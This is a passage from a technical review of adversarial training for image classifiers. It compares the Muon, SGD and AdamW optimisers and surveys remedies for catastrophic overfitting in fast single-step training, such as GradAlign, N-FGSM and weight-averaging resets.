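Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats M as a matrix rather than a list of separate numbers. A matrix stretches its input by different factors, called singular values, along perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the matrix's spectral norm. Muon keeps the directions but sets every non-zero singular value to 1, a step called orthogonalisation.

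Suppose M is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, which are also its singular values. SGD changes the first weight by 2η and the second by η, while Muon changes both by η.

Computing singular values exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result by Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides M by its overall length, here √5, and then repeats

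X ← 1.5 · X − 0.5 · XXᵀX

On a diagonal matrix, this turns each entry s into 1.5s − 0.5s³.

| Steps | First singular value | Second singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Very small singular values take longer. One that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.08 after five steps. The default formula in PyTorch's *Muon* adds a fifth-power term, which raises the same value to 0.70 in five steps, though the values then keep moving around 1 instead of settling.

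AdamW's first step on this diagonal matrix would be the same as Muon's. The two differ when the entries of M form a pattern, such as when all four are 1. AdamW's first update then also has four entries of 1 and a spectral norm of 2, while Muon's has four entries of 0.5 and a spectral norm of 1. In a 512-by-512 layer, the spectral norm of AdamW's first update could be as high as 512.

Muon works only on matrices. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) follow the usual practice of reshaping a convolutional layer's filters into a matrix and using a standard optimiser for biases and other remaining parameters.

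### Five networks on CIFAR-10

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the three optimisers on a PreAct ResNet-18 (11 million weights), two wide ResNets (48 and 193 million) and two vision transformers, ViT-B (86 million) and ViT-L (303 million). They trained each network for 100 epochs against ten steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The budgets were 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 12 in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all pixel values.

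Some runs used both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks in training, with one picked at random for each batch. The table gives these runs' union robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. This is the share of images on which the network withstands all three of the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 40.4% → 35.1% | 36.5% → 32.4% | 39.3% → 37.8% |
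| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7% → 31.4% | 37.2% → 35.0% | 37.9% → 37.1% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5% → 33.3% | 34.7% → 34.6% | 39.2% → 11.1% |
| ViT-B | 29.6% → 24.8% | 12.0% → 13.5% | 27.0% → 19.2% |
| ViT-L | 32.5% → 26.6% | 11.2% → 10.6% | 28.2% → 21.6% |

On the PreAct ResNet-18, SGD peaks about a point higher than Muon but loses much more to robust overfitting. On the transformers, SGD is ahead throughout, and AdamW does little better than random guessing among ten classes.

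Muon failed differently on the larger wide ResNet. Its final accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1% under the ℓ1 attack, but only from 40.0% to 37.9% under the ℓ∞ attack. Yan and colleagues call this robust overfitting, but it may have another cause, because accuracy collapsed under only one of the two training attacks.

The next table gives ℓ∞ robust accuracy after training against ℓ∞ attacks alone.

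| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 45.8% → 41.7% | 39.6% → 38.6% | 43.9% → 43.7% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% → 37.2% | 42.5% → 41.4% | 46.7% → 43.8% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% → 39.2% | 42.6% → 40.9% | 46.6% → 46.8% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% → 26.2% | 12.1% → 12.9% | 30.4% → 19.9% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% → 25.6% | 12.9% → 6.1% | 31.8% → 23.0% |

Muon has its clearest lead on the wide ResNets. When training used only ℓ1 or only ℓ2 attacks, Muon also finished 3.5 to 7.1 points more robust than SGD against the training attack on all three convolutional networks. On the transformers, SGD was again ahead, except in one ViT-L run where SGD trained badly.

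Muon also learned faster. On the PreAct ResNet-18, it reached 40% to 44% union robust accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs, when SGD was at 25% to 35%. But SGD's learning rate was still high then, and adversarially trained networks usually improve sharply once it falls, so a shorter schedule might have closed much of the gap. Muon's orthogonalisation added little time. Training the larger wide ResNet against two norms took 52 hours 45 minutes with Muon, 52 hours 6 minutes with AdamW and 51 hours 59 minutes with SGD.

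### ImageNet and SAM

On ImageNet, SGD did clearly better than Muon and AdamW. Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. Union robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was 20.2% for SGD, 16.2% for Muon and 2.5% for AdamW. By the end of training, it had fallen to 7.8% for SGD and 2.5% for Muon, but had risen to 6.4% for AdamW. The standard error is about 0.9 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain SGD's four-point lead over Muon. However, SGD started at a learning rate of 1.0 and the other two at 0.0001, and Yan and colleagues say that Muon needs more tuning at this scale.

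They also tested SAM, whose weight shift is very close to AWP's when training uses adversarial examples.

| Network and training attack | SAM | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, union | 40.6% → 40.5% | 37.9% → 37.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, ℓ∞ | 46.1% → 46.2% | 46.7% → 43.8% |
| ViT-B, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, union | 28.0% → 29.0% | 27.0% → 19.2% |
| ViT-B, ℓ∞ | 28.1% → 28.5% | 30.4% → 19.9% |

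SAM shows almost no late decline, as AWP did in earlier experiments, but Muon does not reliably prevent one. SAM took 12% longer than Muon in the one run for which the paper gives both times.

An optimiser and a weight shift do different jobs, so training can use both. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026) notes that earlier theory gives no explicit mechanism for Muon to steer towards flat regions. Zhong and colleagues combined Muon with a version of SAM whose weight shift is also orthogonalised, and got the best clean accuracy on ImageNet among the methods they tested. They did not measure robustness to attacks.

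### How fair is the comparison?

SGD's results on the wide ResNets are surprisingly poor. Yan and colleagues report 44.1% accuracy for WideResNet-34-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, while plain adversarial training with SGD reached 52.6% under AutoAttack in the AWP experiments and 53.4% in Li and Spratling's. Even Muon's 46.7% is well below both. The choice of attack can't explain the gap, because Yan and colleagues' SGD-trained network also had only 46.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 56.1% under 20-step PGD in the AWP experiments.

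The learning rate may be the reason, since the paper gives a single starting rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, ten times the usual value for SGD. In Rice and colleagues' tests, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 already lowered peak robust accuracy by about four points. The comparison on the PreAct ResNet-18 is more trustworthy because SGD's 45.8% is much closer to other published results. SGD reaches a higher peak than Muon in that comparison, but Muon's final network is better.

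The transformers have a similar problem. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 against the same ℓ∞ budget. With a stepwise schedule, it reached 49.1% under AutoAttack with SGD and 46.8% with AdamW. They started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, gave each optimiser its own learning rate and weight decay, and clipped the gradient to a maximum norm of 1. Without clipping, the gradient exploded early in training and accuracy stayed at 10%. AdamW's near-collapse in the newer study therefore probably reflects the training recipe more than the optimiser. SGD's 31.0% in the newer study is also 18 points below Mo and colleagues' result, which used an initial learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.001. Even with clipping, though, a Swin-B transformer trained with AdamW and a stepwise schedule ended at 10%, compared with 46.9%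 for SGD.

Checkpoint selection also distorts the comparison. Yan and colleagues chose the "best" checkpoint by ℓ∞ robustness on a small validation set, even when the network was trained against a different attack. For the WideResNet-34-10 trained with SGD against ℓ1 attacks, this picked a checkpoint with 33.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attack, although the network reached 51.0% by the end of training. Muon's lead over SGD in this setting is therefore 20 points at the "best" checkpoint but only 7 at the end. The paper also doesn't report the spread over random seeds, so gaps such as 37.7% against 37.9% are not evidence of a real difference.

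Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, ran a better-controlled comparison, but without adversarial training. They tuned the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimiser and used three random seeds. On ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, Muon had the highest average accuracy with both a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. With the ResNet-18, SGD was slightly more accurate than Muon on two of the four families of corruption. These corruptions are not designed to fool the model, as adversarial attacks are, so the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness.

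Evidence against Adam-type optimisers is more consistent. Pang and colleagues had already found them worse for adversarial training, testing each optimiser at one learning rate. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate learners on clean images and on each kind of attack. Replacing SGD with Adam for the learner trained on ℓ∞ attacks reduced accuracy under AutoAttack. Using Adam only for the clean learner gave the highest clean accuracy with similar robustness.

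### What does Muon's weight bound explain?

Muon's update has a spectral norm of about 1, so one step can change a layer's spectral norm only slightly:

‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ) · ‖W‖ + η

If ‖W‖ is 1/λ, weight decay reduces the norm by η and the update increases it by at most η, so the norm can't grow further. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay in effect minimises the loss subject to this limit.

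With Yan and colleagues' weight decay of 0.0005, the limit on a layer's spectral norm is 2,000, or 2,200 allowing for errors in Newton–Schulz iteration. The largest spectral norms they measured were between about 1 and 55. A layer would approach the limit only if nearly every update pushed it in the same direction, but real updates partly cancel. At the transformers' starting learning rate of 0.001, all the updates in a 100-epoch run could add only about 14.5 to the norm, so weight decay hardly affects the bound.

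Guaranteeing robustness would mean multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers, since each layer can magnify a change in its input by at most its own norm. For a plain 18-layer network at the limit, the product is about 10⁵⁹, and the correct class's score would have to lead by more than that to rule out a successful attack of size 8/255. ResNets also use batch normalisation, so the norms of the weight matrices alone don't determine how sensitive the network is. Yan and colleagues accept that their bound is not a usable certificate.

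Such products can be very loose even when training controls the weights directly. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a product bound of 10²⁶⁴, although its largest activation on one batch was 160. Small networks can have much tighter bounds. For a CIFAR-10 network, Newhouse and colleagues combined Muon with a method that caps singular values and obtained a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for a network trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both networks had about 45% clean accuracy, but the capped one stayed more accurate under larger ℓ2 attacks. The networks differed in both the optimiser and the cap, so the comparison doesn't isolate Muon's contribution.

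The bound can help explain stability. Muon's step size doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient, so an exploding gradient can't cause a huge step. This may be why Muon trained the transformers without collapsing, although SGD has no such protection and did better. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if AdamW converges in full-batch training, no single weight exceeds 1/λ in size. This limits the spectral norm less tightly than Muon's bound does, but it means Muon is not the only optimizer that can prevent unlimited growth.

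The measured norms don't match the optimisers' order of robustness either. On the PreAct ResNet-18, AdamW produced the smallest spectral norms and the least robust network. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value fits the robustness results better. It stayed near 5 for Muon and at a similar level for SGD, but rose to about 50 for AdamW within 30 epochs. This might help explain why AdamW was less robust, but not the differences between SGD and Muon.

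Yan and colleagues also argue that Muon lowers the loss as much as possible per unit of change in the weights. This is true only if we measure the change by its spectral norm. For the diagonal gradient with entries 2 and 1, a small Muon step lowers the loss by 3η and an SGD step by 5η. Dividing by the spectral norm of each update gives 3 for Muon and 2.5 for SGD. Dividing by its ordinary length (the Frobenius norm) gives 2.12 for Muon and 2.24 for SGD, so SGD lowers the loss more per unit of change. The argument also assumes that the adversarial loss is smooth, but it can have kinks.

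### Does the optimiser suit the attack?

A different theory starts from the solution each optimiser tends towards when many fit the data. For example, many choices of weights let a linear classifier give the input (2, 1) a score of 1. Among these, gradient descent tends towards the weights with the smallest ordinary length, and Adam towards those with the smallest maximum absolute value. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends towards the smallest sum of absolute values. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times that sum, and an ℓ1 attack of size ε lowers it by ε times the largest absolute weight.

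| Method | Weights | Damage, ℓ∞ attack | Damage, ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 0.50ε | 0.50ε |
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.60ε | 0.40ε |
| Adam | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67ε | 0.33ε |

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) studies the optimiser's implicit bias in adversarial training of linear models. Under ℓ∞ attacks, coordinate descent can generalise much better than gradient descent, although the optimiser's bias matters less as the budget grows. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Adam and Muon have corresponding biases in a class of neural networks, with Muon biased towards small spectral norms.

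This theory could explain why Adam does badly against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also predicts that Adam should do well against ℓ1 attacks. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, AdamW had the lowest final ℓ1 accuracy on all three convolutional networks trained against that attack. The preferences of linear models therefore don't fully explain AdamW's weakness.

Which solution Muon reaches also depends on its implementation. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that in linear classification, Muon with a fixed number of Newton–Schulz steps reaches the same solution as gradient descent. Implementations divide the momentum matrix M by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant, typically 10⁻⁷. Once the gradient is much smaller than this constant, the division no longer cancels out the gradient's size, so Muon's steps become proportional to the gradient. Adversarial training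 of deep networks probably stops long before that point, since Liu and colleagues found that gradients were still sizeable late in training.

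## Can smoothing keep single-step adversarial training from collapsing?

The attack takes up most of the time in adversarial training, whichever optimiser updates the weights. Replacing PGD-10 with a single FGSM step makes training at least five times faster, but the network can lose all its robustness to stronger attacks within one epoch. Keeping the loss nearly linear around each image usually prevents this collapse, as does adding strong random noise before the attack. These methods still do worse than PGD-10 when the perturbation budget is large, and researchers disagree about what changes inside the network when it collapses.

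### What a single step saves

FGSM training computes two gradients per step, one for the attack and one for the weight update. PGD-10 training computes eleven, which suggests it takes 5.5 times as long. Li and Spratling measured a ratio of about seven, and *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) gives a ratio of ten.

Most researchers thought FGSM training was useless against multi-step attacks until Wong and colleagues made it work with a random start. They draw a random change η between −ε and ε for each pixel value, take one step from there, and clip the result:

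δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y)), −ε, +ε)

They combined this with a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic, which stores most numbers in 16 bits. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The test attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
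| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

In the paper's headline comparison, single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original seven-step recipe. But seven-step training with the same learning-rate schedule and arithmetic reached 45% in only 17 minutes. Using a single step therefore makes training less than three times faster, and the rest of the speedup comes from the faster recipe and a different network.

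Single-step training can produce genuine robustness. Wong and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks with a method that computes the exact worst case instead of searching for it. For perturbations of up to 0.1, the method certified 96.8% accuracy after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### From 45% to 0.5% in one epoch

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a case in detail while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Accuracy on held-out images under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network kept classifying FGSM examples correctly. Pan repeated the run, saving the network every 25 batches, and found that the whole fall took about 75 batches.

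Short attacks can miss the collapse entirely. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was defeating the network. Stopping training in time can preserve some robustness. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and ended training when it dropped suddenly. This gave plain FGSM 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy because training ended so early.

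### Why one step stops finding the worst input

FGSM finds the worst input only if the input gradient keeps the same signs throughout the budget, as it does when the loss is linear. Suppose that moving an image a distance r in the FGSM direction changes the loss by

r − 1.5r²

and that the budget is 1. The slope at the clean image is 1, so FGSM moves the full distance to r = 1, where the loss is 0.5 lower than at the start. The worst input is at r = 1/3, where the loss is 0.17 higher. Training on the FGSM example would then teach the network nothing about its real weakness.

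FGSM training can even encourage this curvature, because its objective includes the loss only at the point where the step lands. The network can lower that loss by becoming robust, or by curving the loss surface so that the step overshoots the inputs where the loss is high.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the input gradients at a clean image and at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are almost at right angles. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which training collapsed. Before then, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so one step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps did.

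The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector that magnified noise, and its weights grew much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

Pan's measurements support this order of events. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness fell only afterward. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports that in a simple network, high local linearity may be enough to prevent a collapse but is not necessary.

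### GradAlign

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds the missing alignment to the FGSM training loss as a penalty:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓ L(x), ∇ₓ L(x + η)))

where η is a random change within the budget. If the two gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4λ. Making either gradient longer changes nothing, whereas CURE and the plain gradient penalty both depend on the gradients' length. LLR searches for the point where linearity fails most, but GradAlign needs only one random point.

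The next table compares these penalties, each added to FGSM training of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each network was trained without early stopping, then tested after the last epoch against 50-step PGD with the same perturbation budget used in its training.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + gradient penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
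| FGSM + CURE | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, two steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD-10 | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, all three smoothing penalties prevent the collapse, with little difference between them. At 16/255, GradAlign is clearly the best, while the gradient penalty's results vary widely between runs. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's accuracy fell to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255. Both are well above zero, so GradAlign had prevented the collapse and not just made it harder to detect.

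Computing the gradient of GradAlign's penalty requires double backpropagation, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Two-step PGD computes three gradients to FGSM's two, and at a budget of 8/255 it is slightly more robust than GradAlign. GradAlign is therefore worth the extra computation mainly at larger budgets, where two-step PGD can also collapse. GradAlign also does not prevent robust overfitting. Networks trained with it for up to 200 epochs did not collapse, but their robust accuracy on test images slowly declined.

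### Cheaper penalties

Several later penalties try to keep the loss locally linear with less computation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the gap between the loss and its linear approximation, much as LLR does, and also rescales the attack step. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid double backpropagation with ELLE, a penalty that compares the loss at three points on a line.

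ELLE is less dependable than GradAlign in a benchmark of fast methods whose results Pan reprints. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign averaged 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, so at least one run must have failed badly. On Tiny-ImageNet, ELLE was steady and slightly more accurate, at 18.8% compared with GradAlign's 17.9%.

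Teymourian and colleagues describe another set of remedies, which adjusts the size of the attack step during training. One method chooses the step size by reinforcement learning. Another sets it separately for each image, according to how closely the random noise matches the direction of the gradient.

### Why does random noise help?

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because the training examples then cover the whole budget. Without a random start, FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every PGD-10 example to a corner of the budget, where every pixel value has also moved by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10, so covering the whole budget doesn't seem to matter.

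They proposed instead that the random start works by shortening the attack. The step often pushes a pixel value back towards its original level, and the clip cuts off whatever goes beyond the budget. For α = 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

ε · √(−1.25³/6 + 1.25²/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.89ε

or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no noise did just as well as the random start (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping), while the full step of 8/255 reached only 36.4%. But shortening the attack only postpones the problem. With a random start, training still collapsed at a budget of 10/255.

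De Jorge and colleagues found that more noise works better, which is hard to explain by a shorter attack. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step, and doesn't clip the result back to the budget:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y)), with η between −2ε and 2ε

The root-mean-square change is now about 1.5ε, much larger than in plain FGSM, yet training did not collapse at any budget in their main tests. Increasing the step without noise did not help. Larger steps also needed more noise. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%.

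The loss around images looked as smooth after N-FGSM training as after GradAlign training. Strong noise may therefore straighten the loss indirectly, by training the network on points spread over a wide region around each image. N-FGSM matched GradAlign's robustness with about a third of the computation, and it didn't need a new penalty strength for each perturbation budget. It still needed some tuning, and de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise again for a wide ResNet at 16/255, for example. Networks trained with PGD-10 were still more robust, and the gap grew with the budget.

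It is hard to predict which runs will collapse. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the random start collapse to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse, with plain FGSM collapsing to 0.1% while the random start kept 16.5% and N-FGSM kept 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so chance could explain the disagreement.

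### Following the weights through a collapse

To study the collapse, Pan saved the current weights θ and their exponential moving average θ̄, with a decay rate of 0.9995, every 100 batches. The table gives figures for the network with weights θ just before and just after the collapse, 100 batches apart.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
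| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. Pan first had to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics, because with the old ones the network did no better than chance.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights,

θ(a) = θ̄ + a · (θ − θ̄), for a from 0 to 1

and measured the training loss along the way, with a fresh FGSM attack at each point. Over 12 pairs of networks, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% along the same line, mostly beyond a = 0.6. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so gradient descent has no reason to bring them back.

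This finding is consistent with the curvature explanation. The training loss stays flat because it uses an FGSM attack that no longer works. The loss at the true worst input must rise steeply along the line, since PGD-10 fools the network far more often at the end of the line.

The path may also be less flat than the 7.5% change makes it seem. Pan's training recipe uses softened labels, so cross-entropy is about 1.5 even for a perfect fit, compared with 2.3 for random guessing. A 7.5% change in a loss near 2 is almost a fifth of the difference between those two values.

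The robustness of the average needs no special explanation either, because with a decay rate of 0.9995, weights from the 600 updates after a collapse make up only 26% of it. Pan also argues that averaging cancels out random drift, which is true only if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point. If they drift further and further away, as Pan assumes, so does their average. In the benchmark's logs, the average eventually collapsed in 4 of 11 CIFAR-10 runs where the current weights had collapsed, and in all 9 of the CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could check.

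### Resetting the weights to their average

Because the average collapses later or not at all, Pan uses it as a backup. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If this has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average:

θ ← θ̄

It then waits at least three epochs before another reset, and allows five resets in total. The threshold of 8 points is based on earlier runs, where healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the same run reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.9%.

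The reset rule protects a new single-step method that also smooths the network's outputs. Its loss is

CE(f(x), y) + (γ/B) · ‖Z − Z′‖∗ + m · ‖z − z′‖²

Here z and z′ are the class scores for a clean image and its adversarial example, and Z and Z′ collect these scores for a batch of B images. The last term is close to Li and Spratling's AdvLC penalty. The middle term adds up the singular values of the matrix of differences between Z and Z′, which limits how far the attack can move the whole batch's scores. The constants γ and m grow during training.

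The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. All the figures except Pan's come from the benchmark.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| LIET, the best earlier fast method overall | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
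| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Pan's method performs about as well as multi-step training on CIFAR-10 (50.45% over four seeds, against 50.49%) and slightly better on the other two datasets. It takes about half as long, 1.05 hours compared with about two. Single-step training usually saves more time than that, but this loss needs three forward passes per batch. Pan tuned γ and m separately for each dataset, so a lead of a few tenths of a point over PGD is weak evidence that the method is better.

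Most of this robustness comes from the loss, not the resets. None of the CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet runs in the table triggered a reset, and only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs did. Without the reset rule, two of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. But one of those two seeds finished safely with the rule in place without triggering a reset, so small differences in randomness can decide whether a run collapses. The best evidence for resets is the run that triggered one. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no monitoring, also rescued that seed and gave 50.0%.

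Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The rule can also miss a collapse. In one failed run, accuracy stayed high on the held-out images but fell on the test images.

Resets don't fix plain FGSM training. With them, it reached only 38.3% accuracy, about the same as the 37.3% the benchmark gets by averaging the weights and choosing the best checkpoint. With no limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs, and the averaged weights got worse too. A reset undoes the damage from a collapse but doesn't remove the cause, so the training loss still has to discourage collapse.

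### Does the network read the label from the attack?

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. A backdoored network has learned to give a particular answer whenever it detects a hidden pattern, called a trigger. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. If the network learns to recognise this information, it can classify FGSM examples even more accurately than clean images while staying defenceless against other attacks.

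To test the idea of class-wide triggers, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discourages perturbations from resembling the average perturbation for their class. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, this prevented the collapse of FGSM with a random start and raised its final AutoAttack accuracy from zero to 14.8%. The result is consistent with class-wide triggers, but changing the perturbations could also help in other ways. However, after a collapse, the main patterns in the perturbations for different classes overlapped completely, whereas strong triggers should keep them apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the triggers as weak.

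The backdoor account suggests repairing the network with methods that remove backdoors. One epoch of training on clean images did restore stable training, but the collapse tended to return. A more lasting remedy came from the weights, since collapsed networks contained a few that were unusually large. For each weight w in a convolutional layer whose average absolute weight is w̄, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty of roughly

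exp(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10) · |w − w̄|

The penalty has little effect on ordinary weights, since its exponential factor is only 0.002 for a weight five times the average, rising to 1 at eleven times and 7.4 at thirteen times. It kept all three runs stable at 16/255, whereas standard weight decay did not prevent the collapse.

The same penalty partly defends against "unlearnable" data, which contains faint patterns meant to make networks learn them instead of the images. With patterns of size 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7%. At 8/255, it reached only 46.6%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training. The collapse of single-step training and the effect of unlearnable data therefore seem related, but only when the patterns are weak.

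### Shortcuts in particular layers

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), by Lin, Yu and colleagues, also describes a shortcut, but tries to locate it in the network. They randomly changed the weights of one layer at a time and measured how the loss responded before, during and after a collapse. The earlier layers became the most distorted. They conclude that the network had come to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the single-step attack without making the network robust.

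Their remedy, layer-aware weight perturbation, is related to AWP. It shifts the weights to disrupt the shortcuts as they form, and adapts the size of the shift to each layer. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison at 16/255, this method reached 19.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.7% for the weight-outlier penalty added to FGSM with a random start. The outlier penalty reached 22.5% when the training attack started from accumulated earlier perturbations, so the starting point mattered more here than the choice between these remedies. GradAlign collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained it successfully at the same budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that training collapses when λ is too small, which might explain the difference.

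*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) connects the shortcuts to "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss it is meant to raise, as a full FGSM step did in the example. These abnormal examples are closely tied to the start of a collapse, and suppressing them can prevent it. In the benchmark, though, this remedy averaged only 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points.

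Pan's data give little evidence that the collapse comes from a few weights or from the early layers. The eight groups of weights that changed most were all in the later half of the network, and restoring the most-changed groups raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4% to only 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. This doesn't rule out the layer-wise account, because later layers can amplify a small change in an early layer into a large effect. But it makes a repair limited to a few layers less promising, which is why Pan resets the whole network.

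## Do the gains hold with more data, larger models and language models?

On CIFAR-10, training on millions of generated images raises robust accuracy much more than any smoothing method does. The extra images also remove most robust overfitting, so adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) has less of it to reduce, although weight averaging can still help. Researchers have tested smoothing less on other kinds of model. When they fine-tuned CLIP, a vision-language model, a method based on weight perturbation kept clean accuracy high but was no more robust on ImageNet than the best older method. In language models, adversarial training works on a simple classification task, but it is unclear whether smoothing would improve it.

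### The leading image classifiers

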